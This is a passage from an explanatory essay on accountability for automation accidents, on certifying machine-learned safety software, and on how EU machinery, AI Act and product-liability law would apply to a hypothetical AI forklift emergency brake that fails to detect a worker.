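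Accident studies can make overrides look worse than they are, because investigators write long reports about overrides that kill people and seldom hear of those that prevent a crash. In October 2008, false data from one of its three data units made a Qantas Airbus A330 pitch sharply downwards twice. More than 100 people were hurt, but the pilots regained control and landed. The case also shows that three sources of data are not enough if the software handles a fault in one of them badly.

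An override therefore makes most sense where people have information that the machine lacks. The 737 MAX pilots could compare several instruments, while MCAS depended on one sensor. At Überlingen, the controller had less information than TCAS about the aircraft's paths over the next half-minute. Before giving people the power to override, designers should test whether they can tell when the machine is wrong under realistic alarms. Designers must also keep people in practice, as Bainbridge argued, because a pilot may need the skill only once in a career.

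### Who answered for the accidents

Nobody served a prison sentence for causing any of these accidents. The NRC fined Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran Three Mile Island, $155,000. In 1984 the company pleaded guilty to one criminal charge and no contest to six others over false records of leaks before the accident. It paid a $45,000 fine and gave $1 million for emergency planning. Prosecutors did not charge the operators over the cooling pumps.

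Insurers paid $25 million in 1981 to settle claims over economic losses and to fund health research. Courts later rejected about 2,000 injury claims for lack of evidence that radiation had caused the injuries. The plant's owner sued the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, for failing to pass on the warning from Ohio, and accepted a settlement worth $37 million in 1983. The manufacturer therefore bore only a small part of the roughly $1 billion clean-up cost.

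After Überlingen, a Swiss court tried eight Skyguide employees and in 2007 convicted four of negligent homicide, giving three managers suspended prison sentences and fining the other employee. The court looked beyond the controller on duty to those who had let him work alone, which American prosecutors did not do after the Uber crash in Arizona. The controller had become the public face of the failure, though it began well before his shift. He never stood trial; a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him in 2004.

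British courts fined the oil company Total £3.6 million over Buncefield, but fined the firms that had designed and installed the faulty switch only £1,000 each.

Boeing's case took much longer and ended without a conviction. In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged the company with conspiring to defraud the government, alleging that two employees had misled regulators about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility for those acts and avoided prosecution on condition that it improved its compliance. The department's *United States v. The Boeing Company* describes what followed. In May 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. A judge rejected a proposed guilty plea that December, and in May 2025 the two sides agreed that the department would drop the charge.

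In return, Boeing promised to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families, and safety and quality measures. Fortune (2025) reports that the deal also let the company choose its own compliance consultant. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he believed he had no authority to refuse, but he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to Insurance Journal. The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge in March 2026, holding that it had no jurisdiction to review whether the dismissal served the public interest. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that the court refused to rehear the case in May.

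Prosecutors tried only one individual, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. A Texas jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022. Prosecutors had accused him of misleading regulators about MCAS, not of designing it, so a conviction would not have settled who was responsible for making it rely on one sensor. The charge against Boeing also concerned misleading regulators and left the same question open.

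The civil cases gave families a clearer answer about responsibility. Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose name is on the failed Fifth Circuit petition, lost her husband Mick in the Ethiopian crash. At a trial in Chicago in August 2026, she heard Boeing admit full responsibility for the crash in open court for the first time (Finn, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). The jury awarded the family $29 million (CP24, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family*, 2026). Earlier awards to other families included $28.45 million and $49.5 million, and Boeing settled nearly all the other claims confidentially (La Télé, *Crash d’un 737 MAX*, 2026).

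Boeing's admission spared the families a dispute over fault like the one in the Florida Autopilot case, but it also gave the jury less reason to hear who had approved the single sensor and why.

### Why learned software is hard to certify

A conventional pressure trip follows a rule that engineers wrote in advance and can check, whereas software that learned its behaviour from data has no such rule. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on using AI in safety functions. The report notes that established safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it.

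The report describes several obstacles. Training data takes the place of a written specification, so an inspector cannot trace a behaviour to a specific requirement. Engineers also cannot easily correct one fault in isolation, because adding training examples of leaks in fog may change how the software responds to leaks in sunlight. Conditions can drift from the training data as sensors age or raw materials change, and the software may then give a wrong answer with high confidence.

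Testing can only partly compensate. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails no more than 1 time in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, and for 1 in 10,000 it needs about 30,000. The tests must resemble the conditions the system will face in use, and the company may have to start again if it retrains the software. It can run many of the tests in simulation, but then has to show that the simulation is realistic enough.

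The technical report grades AI by its role in relation to the safety function. The examples here are illustrations:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety system, either making its decisions or only helping to check it | A network that uses vibration to decide when to stop a turbine |
| B | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A tool that helps write the shutdown program |
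| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A controller that alters how often the shutdown has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Planning software on an isolated computer |

The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can verify Class I technology with existing standards, just as they can verify a simple formula when they understand every term. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing and monitoring. No adequate methods existed for Class III when the report appeared, so it offers no accepted way to use that technology at Levels A to C. Its example table limits software that keeps learning during operation to Level D.

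Level C is easy to overlook because the AI has no part in the safety function. In the reactor example, suppose an AI controller raises output by running closer to the limits, and dangerous pressure arises five times in ten years instead of the one time used in the original calculation. Even if the shutdown still fails only 1 time in 100, explosions would be five times as frequent as the target allows.

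### Conventional protection around the AI

The technical report describes three designs that limit the harm from a faulty AI component, and engineers can combine them:

- *A back-up.* A monitor detects unusual inputs or unsafe outputs and switches to a simpler controller or turns the machine off.
- *A supervisor with fixed limits.* The AI chooses freely within a safe range, and conventional equipment blocks anything outside it.
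- *Several AI systems.* The design compares or combines their answers. This helps little if all of them learned from the same flawed data.

A supervisor with fixed limits is closest to ordinary plant practice. An AI can adjust a reactor's temperature to save energy while a separate pressure trip remains ready to shut the reactor down. Inspectors need to certify the trip, but they need to understand the AI only well enough to show that it cannot disable the trip or trigger it too often.

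If the limits are too tight, the AI can do no more than a simple controller could, but if they are set without allowing for how slowly the plant responds, the shutdown comes too late. For example, if the level in a tank rises by 2 centimetres a second and the valve takes 10 seconds to close, the shutdown must begin at least 20 centimetres below the brim.

A person can also act as the supervisor, but according to the technical report, this may not reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. In the report's example, a driver takes over from a self-driving car because she cannot understand why it is going so slowly, unaware of black ice on the road. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, she can override the automatic system but lacks the information to see that it is acting sensibly.

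A new series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the technical report's guidance into requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part covers both AI within safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI systems. BSI also includes security threats in the scope, which matter because an attacker who disables the conventional layer removes that protection. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

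Conventional protection works best when simple equipment, such as a pressure sensor, can measure the danger. It helps less when a person is walking behind a pallet and only a camera with learned software can tell the two apart. A simple sensor could stop the machine for every nearby object, but the machine might then stop too often to do much work. If the company relies on the camera instead, the learned software becomes part of the safety function and itself needs certification. The EU's Machinery Regulation has special rules for this case.

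## An AI emergency brake on a forklift under European Union law

Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing for the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, give the example of a warehouse forklift whose AI should detect an imminent collision and apply the emergency brake. A worker steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the AI doesn't recognise her, and the brake never engages. There is no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the AI itself was at fault.

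In their example, the driver stops just in time. Suppose instead that he has come to trust the brake and waits a moment for it to act. The forklift is travelling at 10 km/h, or 2.8 metres a second, and needs 1.9 metres to stop once the brakes are on. The worker appears 6 metres ahead. With these invented figures, the stopping distances are:

- AI brake that reacts in 0.3 seconds: 0.3 × 2.8 + 1.9 ≈ 2.7 metres
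- Attentive driver who reacts in 1 second: 1 × 2.8 + 1.9 = 4.7 metres
- Driver who reacts after 2 seconds: 2 × 2.8 + 1.9 = 7.5 metres

The forklift hits her and breaks her hip. Either a working brake or an attentive driver would have prevented the injury.

Most of the EU laws that bear on such an accident are new, and they start to apply at different times:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
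| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules, for products first marketed from that day |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties for its main list of high-risk uses, such as ranking emergency patients |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's duties for AI in products such as medical devices, and the deadline for equivalent requirements for machinery |

Suppose the warehouse bought the forklift new in March 2027 and the accident happened a year later. The Machinery Regulation and the new liability rules would both apply, but the extra requirements for AI in machinery might not exist yet.

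### What the manufacturer must do before the sale

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. A manufacturer must first try to design hazards out of a machine, then protect people from those that remain, and only then rely on warnings and training. The manufacturer must also consider foreseeable misuse and ensure that foreseeable human error during operation does not lead to a hazardous situation. Drivers can be expected to relax when a brake nearly always works, so the forklift's manufacturer could not address this risk just by telling them in the manual to stay alert.

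The Regulation also directs manufacturers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Driving a Level 2 car requires roughly this kind of monitoring, but the Regulation does not cover ordinary motor vehicles.

Further requirements apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy:

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
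- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning.
- Software that performs a safety function must be able to record data about its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

If these requirements cover the forklift's brake, the missing record is itself a breach. But the Regulation requires this data only so that a national authority can check whether the machine complies. It gives the driver and the workers' safety representative no right to see the data, so the unionists' complaint might remain unanswered even if the forklift had recorded everything.

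An outside body must also examine some AI safety systems before they go on sale. For most machines, the manufacturer checks its own compliance. Annex I of the Regulation lists products that face stricter rules, including safety components and built-in systems that use machine learning, behave in a self-evolving way and perform a safety function. According to draft minutes from the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, products on this list always need a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved to assess products. European Union lawmakers justified this by citing such systems' opacity and dependence on data, among other characteristics.

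If a machine proves dangerous after it is sold, the national authority must also require the manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall it, even if it meets every requirement. The correction must cover every affected machine the manufacturer has sold in the EU. After the accident, the authority therefore has more power than the driver or his employer to protect other warehouse workers.

### Whether a trained brake counts as "self-evolving"

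Most machine-learning software stops learning before it is sold. A manufacturer would typically train a forklift's brake on thousands of images of people and boxes, then stop its training before sale. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers such a brake or only one that keeps learning in the warehouse.

Intertek (2025) argues that the definition covers both, because a fixed network's behaviour still comes from learning and not from rules that an engineer wrote. Intertek sells testing services and would gain from a broad definition. The Regulation's introductory text excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A manufacturer could argue that this exclusion applies because its brake can no longer learn, but nobody programmed the brake step by step to recognise a person,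 so the exclusion doesn't clearly fit.

The broad reading suits the rule's purpose better. A fixed network is as hard to inspect as one that keeps learning, and it depends as much on its training images. If those images included few people crouching or carrying boxes, the brake may miss such people whether or not the network is still learning.

Even under the narrow reading, some manufacturers might need an outside assessment, because a separate list in Annex I covers protective devices that detect people. Manufacturers may certify these devices themselves only if they fully apply official standards that cover all the relevant requirements. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows European work on occupational risks, the Regulation does not yet have such standards for AI. The list is more certain to cover a detector sold separately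 than one built into a forklift.

The European Commission is preparing a guide that could settle the meaning in practice. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, including one on cybersecurity, but that the editors had not agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The Commission's guide won't bind the courts, but manufacturers need to know soon whether to book a notified body, because the Regulation applies from January 2027.

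### A forklift without a driver

Some warehouses use forklifts that drive themselves, and the Machinery Regulation sets out what their supervisor can do. The supervisor watches remotely, and not necessarily all the time. The system must show the supervisor completely and accurately where the machine is and what it is doing, and must alert the supervisor when a danger requires intervention. The machine must not be able to run when the supervisory function is off.

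The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. To do any of these, the supervisor must be able to see the machine's movements and working area, directly or through a camera, and the protective devices must be working. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, whatever the supervisor orders. A driverless forklift must therefore work inside a protected enclosure or be able to detect people and obstacles, and some will need both.

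This division of authority is sensible because it doesn't rely on a distant person to notice a worker stepping out from behind boxes. It also prevents a mistaken remote command from switching off the protection, a risk that the Waymo school-bus case showed on the road. But the arrangement depends on the detector, because if the AI misses the worker and raises no alert, the supervisor has no reason to press stop.

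A forklift with a driver aboard falls outside these provisions. The driver must have a main brake within reach, but the manufacturer doesn't have to give him the view of the machine's working area that a remote supervisor gets. He can see the warehouse himself, but not whether the AI has recognised the person in front of him.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act sets the EU's general standard for human oversight of high-risk systems. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight should reduce the risks that remain after other safeguards, and should suit the level of risk, the system's autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The developer may build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the user to carry out, or both.

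The article then lists five things that an overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They don't all suit an emergency brake:

| The overseer must be able to | On the forklift |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect faults or unexpected behaviour | The driver learns that the brake may miss people behind boxes, and a light warns him of a dirty camera |
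| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much | Training shows him real failures of the brake |
| Interpret the output correctly | He can tell a collision warning from a fault warning |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | He can drive without the AI, or release the brake after a false alarm |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | He can press the ordinary brake or the emergency stop |

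When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the article also normally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The list works best when the AI gives a person an output to judge. A radiologist can examine a suspicious spot that the AI has flagged and reject it, but the forklift's brake failed by doing nothing, so the driver had no output to interpret or override. The first item is the most useful here, because a warning about a dirty camera could have led the driver to slow down before anyone stepped out. If the camera was clean and the network didn't recognise the worker, a forklift could satisfy all five items and still hit her.

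The article also covers what people must be able to do without addressing how often they succeed. Green objected to many oversight policies for the same reason. To measure this, the manufacturer could have trained drivers work with a reliable brake for a month, then disable the AI without telling them, hide a dummy behind boxes, and count how many stop in time.

Article 26 of the AI Act gives duties to the organisation that uses a high-risk system, which the Act calls the deployer. A deployer must:

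- follow the instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative enough
- monitor the system, stop using it if it seems dangerous, and report serious incidents
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell workers and their representatives before introducing the system at work.

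In the forklift case, these duties would fall on the warehouse company. It would have to give the driver enough training and support to oversee the brake, so it would be harder to hold him solely responsible for a failure to do so. However, under a law passed in July 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 will apply directly to the forklift.

### How machinery left the AI Act's main rules

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a programme to simplify digital law, took effect on 27 July. The AI Act divides product laws into two groups. Its high-risk duties apply directly to products in the first group, such as medical devices. For products in the second, such as aircraft, equivalent requirements have to come through the product's own legislation. The regulation moved machinery from the first group to the second.

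The European Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including those on human oversight (Article 14), risk management, training data, record-keeping and accuracy. They must also reflect the Act's provisions on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Either the European Parliament or the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, can block the Commission's text.

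The list of provisions to carry over doesn't include Article 26. From August 2028, the AI Act will therefore require a hospital that uses AI to read mammograms, but not a warehouse that uses an AI brake, to assign competent people with enough authority and support to oversee the system. The Machinery Regulation binds those who make and sell machines, so duties for the warehouse would fit awkwardly there. National governments could fill the gap, because they may still make rules to protect workers who use machines.

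The dispute over "self-evolving" software also affects which AI the new requirements cover. They will apply only to AI that the AI Act classes as high-risk, and an AI safety component is generally high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment. If a fixed network isn't self-evolving, and nothing else about the forklift requires an outside assessment, the new requirements might not cover its brake. That reading of "self-evolving" would exclude a large share of the AI that manufacturers sell.

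The July law also revised the definition of a safety component. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency, such as software that chooses the shortest route between shelves, no longer counts unless its failure would endanger people. The emergency brake still counts because its purpose is to prevent injury. A manufacturer that sold it as "driver assistance" might argue that a forklift whose emergency brake has failed is no more dangerous than one built without it. That argument should fail if drivers have learned to depend on the brake.

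Medical devices remain under the AI Act, but the law postponed their high-risk duties by a year, to August 2028, because standards and national authorities were not ready. Under an exception, a manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline may keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A program for reading scans that reached the market in July 2028 could therefore remain exempt in a private clinic for years. The exception also discourages improvements, since a major redesign would end it.

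### The employer's duties

The warehouse company had duties to its workers before any of these laws. Under an EU directive from 1989, an employer must protect workers' safety in every aspect of their work, and the workers' own duties do not reduce that responsibility. The employer must assess risks, remove them where it can, and train staff when it introduces new equipment. A 2009 directive on work equipment allows only properly trained workers to drive forklifts and similar machines. It also requires employers to organise the work to keep people on foot out of a forklift's path, or to protect them if they have to be there.

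A barrier beside the boxes might have prevented the accident without any AI. A company that removed its barriers because its new forklifts could detect people would have replaced a simple protection with a less reliable one. An inspector should ask about the barriers before asking why the driver was slow.

The driver has a duty to take care of other people as far as he can, given the training and instructions he received. If his supervisor told him the forklift would always stop for people, he had some reason to wait for the brake. If his training covered how the brake can fail and he was looking at his phone, his position is much weaker.

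An employer can also become a manufacturer by modifying a machine. Suppose the warehouse had instead fitted an AI braking kit to an old forklift without the original manufacturer's agreement. If the kit created a new hazard, for example by braking so hard that loads fell off, and that hazard required significant new protection, the warehouse might have to assess the modified forklift as a manufacturer would, and could be liable as one.

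### The injured worker's claim against the manufacturer

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, lets a person injured by a defective product claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. It expressly treats software as a product. The worker can therefore claim against the company that made the forklift, and also against a separate AI supplier if its software made the forklift defective. If the forklift came from outside the EU, she can claim against the importer as well.

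She may recover her losses from the injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. The warehouse can't claim for its damaged shelves under the directive, which excludes property used only for professional purposes.

The worker has to prove that the forklift was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers the product's design, instructions and foreseeable use, and any ability to keep learning. If a product is meant to prevent harm, the court must also consider any failure to do so, which helps the worker because the brake was meant to prevent this kind of accident.

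A single failure might still not be enough. The manufacturer could say that every detector misses some people, and that its instructions warned about workers stepping out from behind obstacles. The worker has a stronger answer if a warehouse camera shows her standing upright in good light two seconds before the impact while the forklift keeps moving. Her case would be weaker if only her arm was visible until the last moment.

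The directive makes it easier for the worker to get evidence. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results or reports of similar failures. It can also require the manufacturer to present technical material in an understandable form, if the cost is proportionate. The court may keep trade secrets confidential, but the manufacturer can't refuse to disclose evidence simply by calling it a secret.

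The court must presume that the forklift was defective if the worker shows any of the following:

- The manufacturer failed to disclose evidence that it had to disclose.
- The forklift broke a mandatory safety requirement designed to prevent this kind of injury.
- An obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If she establishes a defect and her injury is typical of that kind of defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. A collision is the typical result of an emergency brake failure.

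The missing record may not help the worker much. The manufacturer has to disclose only evidence that it has, so it doesn't break the disclosure rule if the forklift never made a record. The worker could argue that the failure to record broke a mandatory requirement. The manufacturer would reply that records help an authority check the machine but don't prevent collisions. A court could accept either argument. If it accepts the manufacturer's, a company that recorded nothing might be in a stronger position than one that kept a record and refused to hand it over.

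The directive also requires the court to presume the defect, or its role in the worker's injury, if technical complexity makes it excessively hard for her to prove and she shows that it is likely. She might show this by having an expert test the same model with a dummy in the same aisle. If the brake missed the dummy in 6 of 20 trials, the manufacturer would have to explain why. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that someone had covered the camera.

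She should also act quickly. The directive gives her three years to sue, starting when she knows, or should know, about the harm, the defect and the company responsible. The Machinery Regulation requires safety data to be kept for only one year. If the forklift did record its decisions in March 2028, the manufacturer could lawfully delete the data in March 2029, while she was still negotiating with an insurer. Another problem is that the warehouse may have the data, and the directive's disclosure rule covers only the company she is suing. Keeping the record of any serious accident until the time to sue had run out would be an inexpensive improvement.

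### The manufacturer's defences

A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. But if it can still send updates to the forklift, it remains liable for software defects and for failing to supply an update needed for safety. If it learned in 2027 that the brake failed to detect people in dark clothing and didn't correct the fault, it could not escape liability by arguing that the forklift met the standards of the day it was sold.

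A certificate from a notified body is useful evidence but not a complete defence. For that, the manufacturer would have to show that obeying the law had caused the defect, which would be unusual. The supplier of the AI has a further defence if the fault lay in the forklift's design, for example because the forklift's manufacturer mounted the camera behind a steel post.

The most important defence for AI may be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A manufacturer might raise it for a network that failed on one unusual combination of clothing and shadow. The manufacturer's own ignorance isn't enough, so ordinary gaps in testing shouldn't qualify. National law can also remove the defence. Finland and Luxembourg did not allow it under the old directive, and a country can keep such a rule if it notifies the Commission.

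The manufacturer can't limit the worker's rights by contract. A licence stating that the driver makes all final decisions, like the one that helped the developer in *Sampson v. HeartWise*, would not exclude the manufacturer's liability to her. The statement might still influence how much safety the court thinks she was entitled to expect.

These rights depend on national legislation, and governments have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. If a country is late, the worker generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. The country's courts would interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she might have a claim against the state for her loss.

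### The driver who failed to brake

The driver's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the worker. Under the directive, as under its predecessor from 1985, a manufacturer pays in full even if someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. Suppose her loss is €300,000 and a court considers the manufacturer 50 percent responsible, the employer 30 percent for the missing barrier, and the driver 20 percent:

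- If each party paid only its own share, the manufacturer would owe €150,000.
- Under the directive, the manufacturer owes her €300,000.

National law determines whether the manufacturer can then recover €90,000 from the employer and €60,000 from the driver.

Under this rule, Tesla would have owed all of the compensation in the Florida Autopilot case instead of a third. But the directive provides only for compensation, so a European court applying it would not have added punitive damages.

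The rule is fair to the worker, who chose neither the forklift nor the driver. The manufacturer can't pay the worker less by blaming someone who was supposed to be watching. The rule might also encourage better design, because the manufacturer must pay the worker in full if drivers predictably come to depend on its brake.

But the rule protects only the victim. The driver's employer may discipline him, and in countries such as Germany, where negligently injuring someone is a crime, prosecutors could charge him. He would then want to show that the brake had failed without warning. Without a record from the forklift, he might have only his own word, like the driver in Texas who said that an automated system had been on. He could therefore become a moral crumple zone even though the manufacturer pays all the compensation.

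The outcome changes if the driver himself is hurt. Suppose the forklift fails to detect a steel rack and he breaks his arm. A court may reduce or refuse his compensation because his own fault contributed to the injury. A worker who stepped out while looking at her phone could lose part of her compensation for the same reason.

### Workers' compensation

The injured worker would probably receive money from an insurance scheme long before a court decided whether the brake was defective. These schemes are national and differ considerably. In Germany, employers fund accident insurance that pays for treatment and lost earnings whoever was at fault. In exchange, she generally can't sue her employer or a colleague over a warehouse accident unless they caused it deliberately. In France, she receives fixed payments without proving fault, and she can claim more if her employer should have known of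 the danger and failed to take necessary precautions.

This makes the manufacturer an important defendant, since in some countries it may be the only one she can sue. If national law allows, an insurer that has paid her can also take over her Product Liability Directive claim. As with driverless cars in Britain, the insurer is usually better equipped than the victim to pursue the manufacturer.

No-fault insurance also weakens the case for blaming the driver, because the worker is paid whether or not the driver was negligent. But it can reduce the employer's incentive to replace the barrier. If the company's premiums hardly change after an accident, safety inspectors have to provide that incentive.

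### One rulebook or two

The case for moving machinery out of the AI Act's main rules is that manufacturers should not have to satisfy two overlapping laws. EUROGIP explains that a manufacturer should in principle not need separate conformity assessments for the AI component and the whole machine. The cost of complying with both laws matters because, according to the Machinery Regulation, about 98 percent of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized. A rule written for machinery can also be more precise than Article 14, which has to cover both a forklift's brake and software that ranks job applicants.

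The saving is probably smaller than it sounds. The AI Act already lets manufacturers combine its risk and quality checks with those of other product laws. For products that remain under the Act's direct rules, a single assessment covers the requirements of both the Act and the relevant product law. Ståhl and Romani make a similar point and attribute the change to lobbying by parts of the machinery industry.

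Ståhl and Romani worry mainly that the Commission's version of the AI Act's protections will be weaker than the original or will come late. Until that version is ready, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that their AI complies, but Ståhl and Romani object that a standard can't create a protection that the law lacks. If a manufacturer ignored the standards, which are voluntary, an authority could enforce only what the Machinery Regulation itself requires.

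They overstate two parts of their case. They describe a two-year "limbo" caused by moving machinery, but the same law postponed the AI Act's duties for products to August 2028, so those duties would not have applied sooner anyway. The danger begins on that date, if the Commission's text is late or weak. They also write that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations, but it does require outside assessment and the recording of safety decisions for self-evolving systems. It lacks detailed rules about training data, and those could matter most for a brake that failed to recognise a person.

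Ståhl and Romani also insist that accountability should rest with those who design, make and deploy the technology, not with workers. The Commission could support this by giving safety representatives access to the brake's records after an accident. The driver would then have some evidence of his own, and other warehouses could learn of the fault sooner.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

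The Product Liability Directive covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so it doesn't help someone who wants to sue the company that used the AI. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. Under that proposal, courts could have ordered users as well as developers of high-risk AI to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output or failure.

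Suppose the forklift had hit a visiting delivery driver, who could sue the warehouse for negligence. He might prove that the warehouse ignored the instruction to clean the camera every week, but he would struggle to prove that the AI failed to detect him because the camera was dirty. The proposed presumption would have helped him establish that link. It would have made less difference to the German warehouse worker, who generally can't sue her employer.

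The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law, but the debate resumed in 2026. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, connects the renewed debate to recent incidents involving AI agents, some of which raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing. On 22 October, the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split over the issue in the European Parliament, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

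Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on the July law, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

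The Product Liability Directive already treats defective software much as it treats a defective charger, so van Sparrentak's comparison doesn't show that a new law is necessary. In reply, Kokalari confuses preventing harm with compensating for it. The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, but it doesn't give an injured person a right to damages, and many of its duties have not begun to apply.

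Van Sparrentak has a better argument when she asks for a law that also covers testing and development. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it neither marketed the product nor put it into service. The forklift's manufacturer could try to use that defence if the forklift was an unsold prototype being tested in the warehouse when it hit the worker. A court might decide that a trial in a working warehouse counts as putting the forklift into service. If the court accepted the defence, the worker would have to sue for negligence under national law and prove what the manufacturer had done wrong, without the directive's presumptions.
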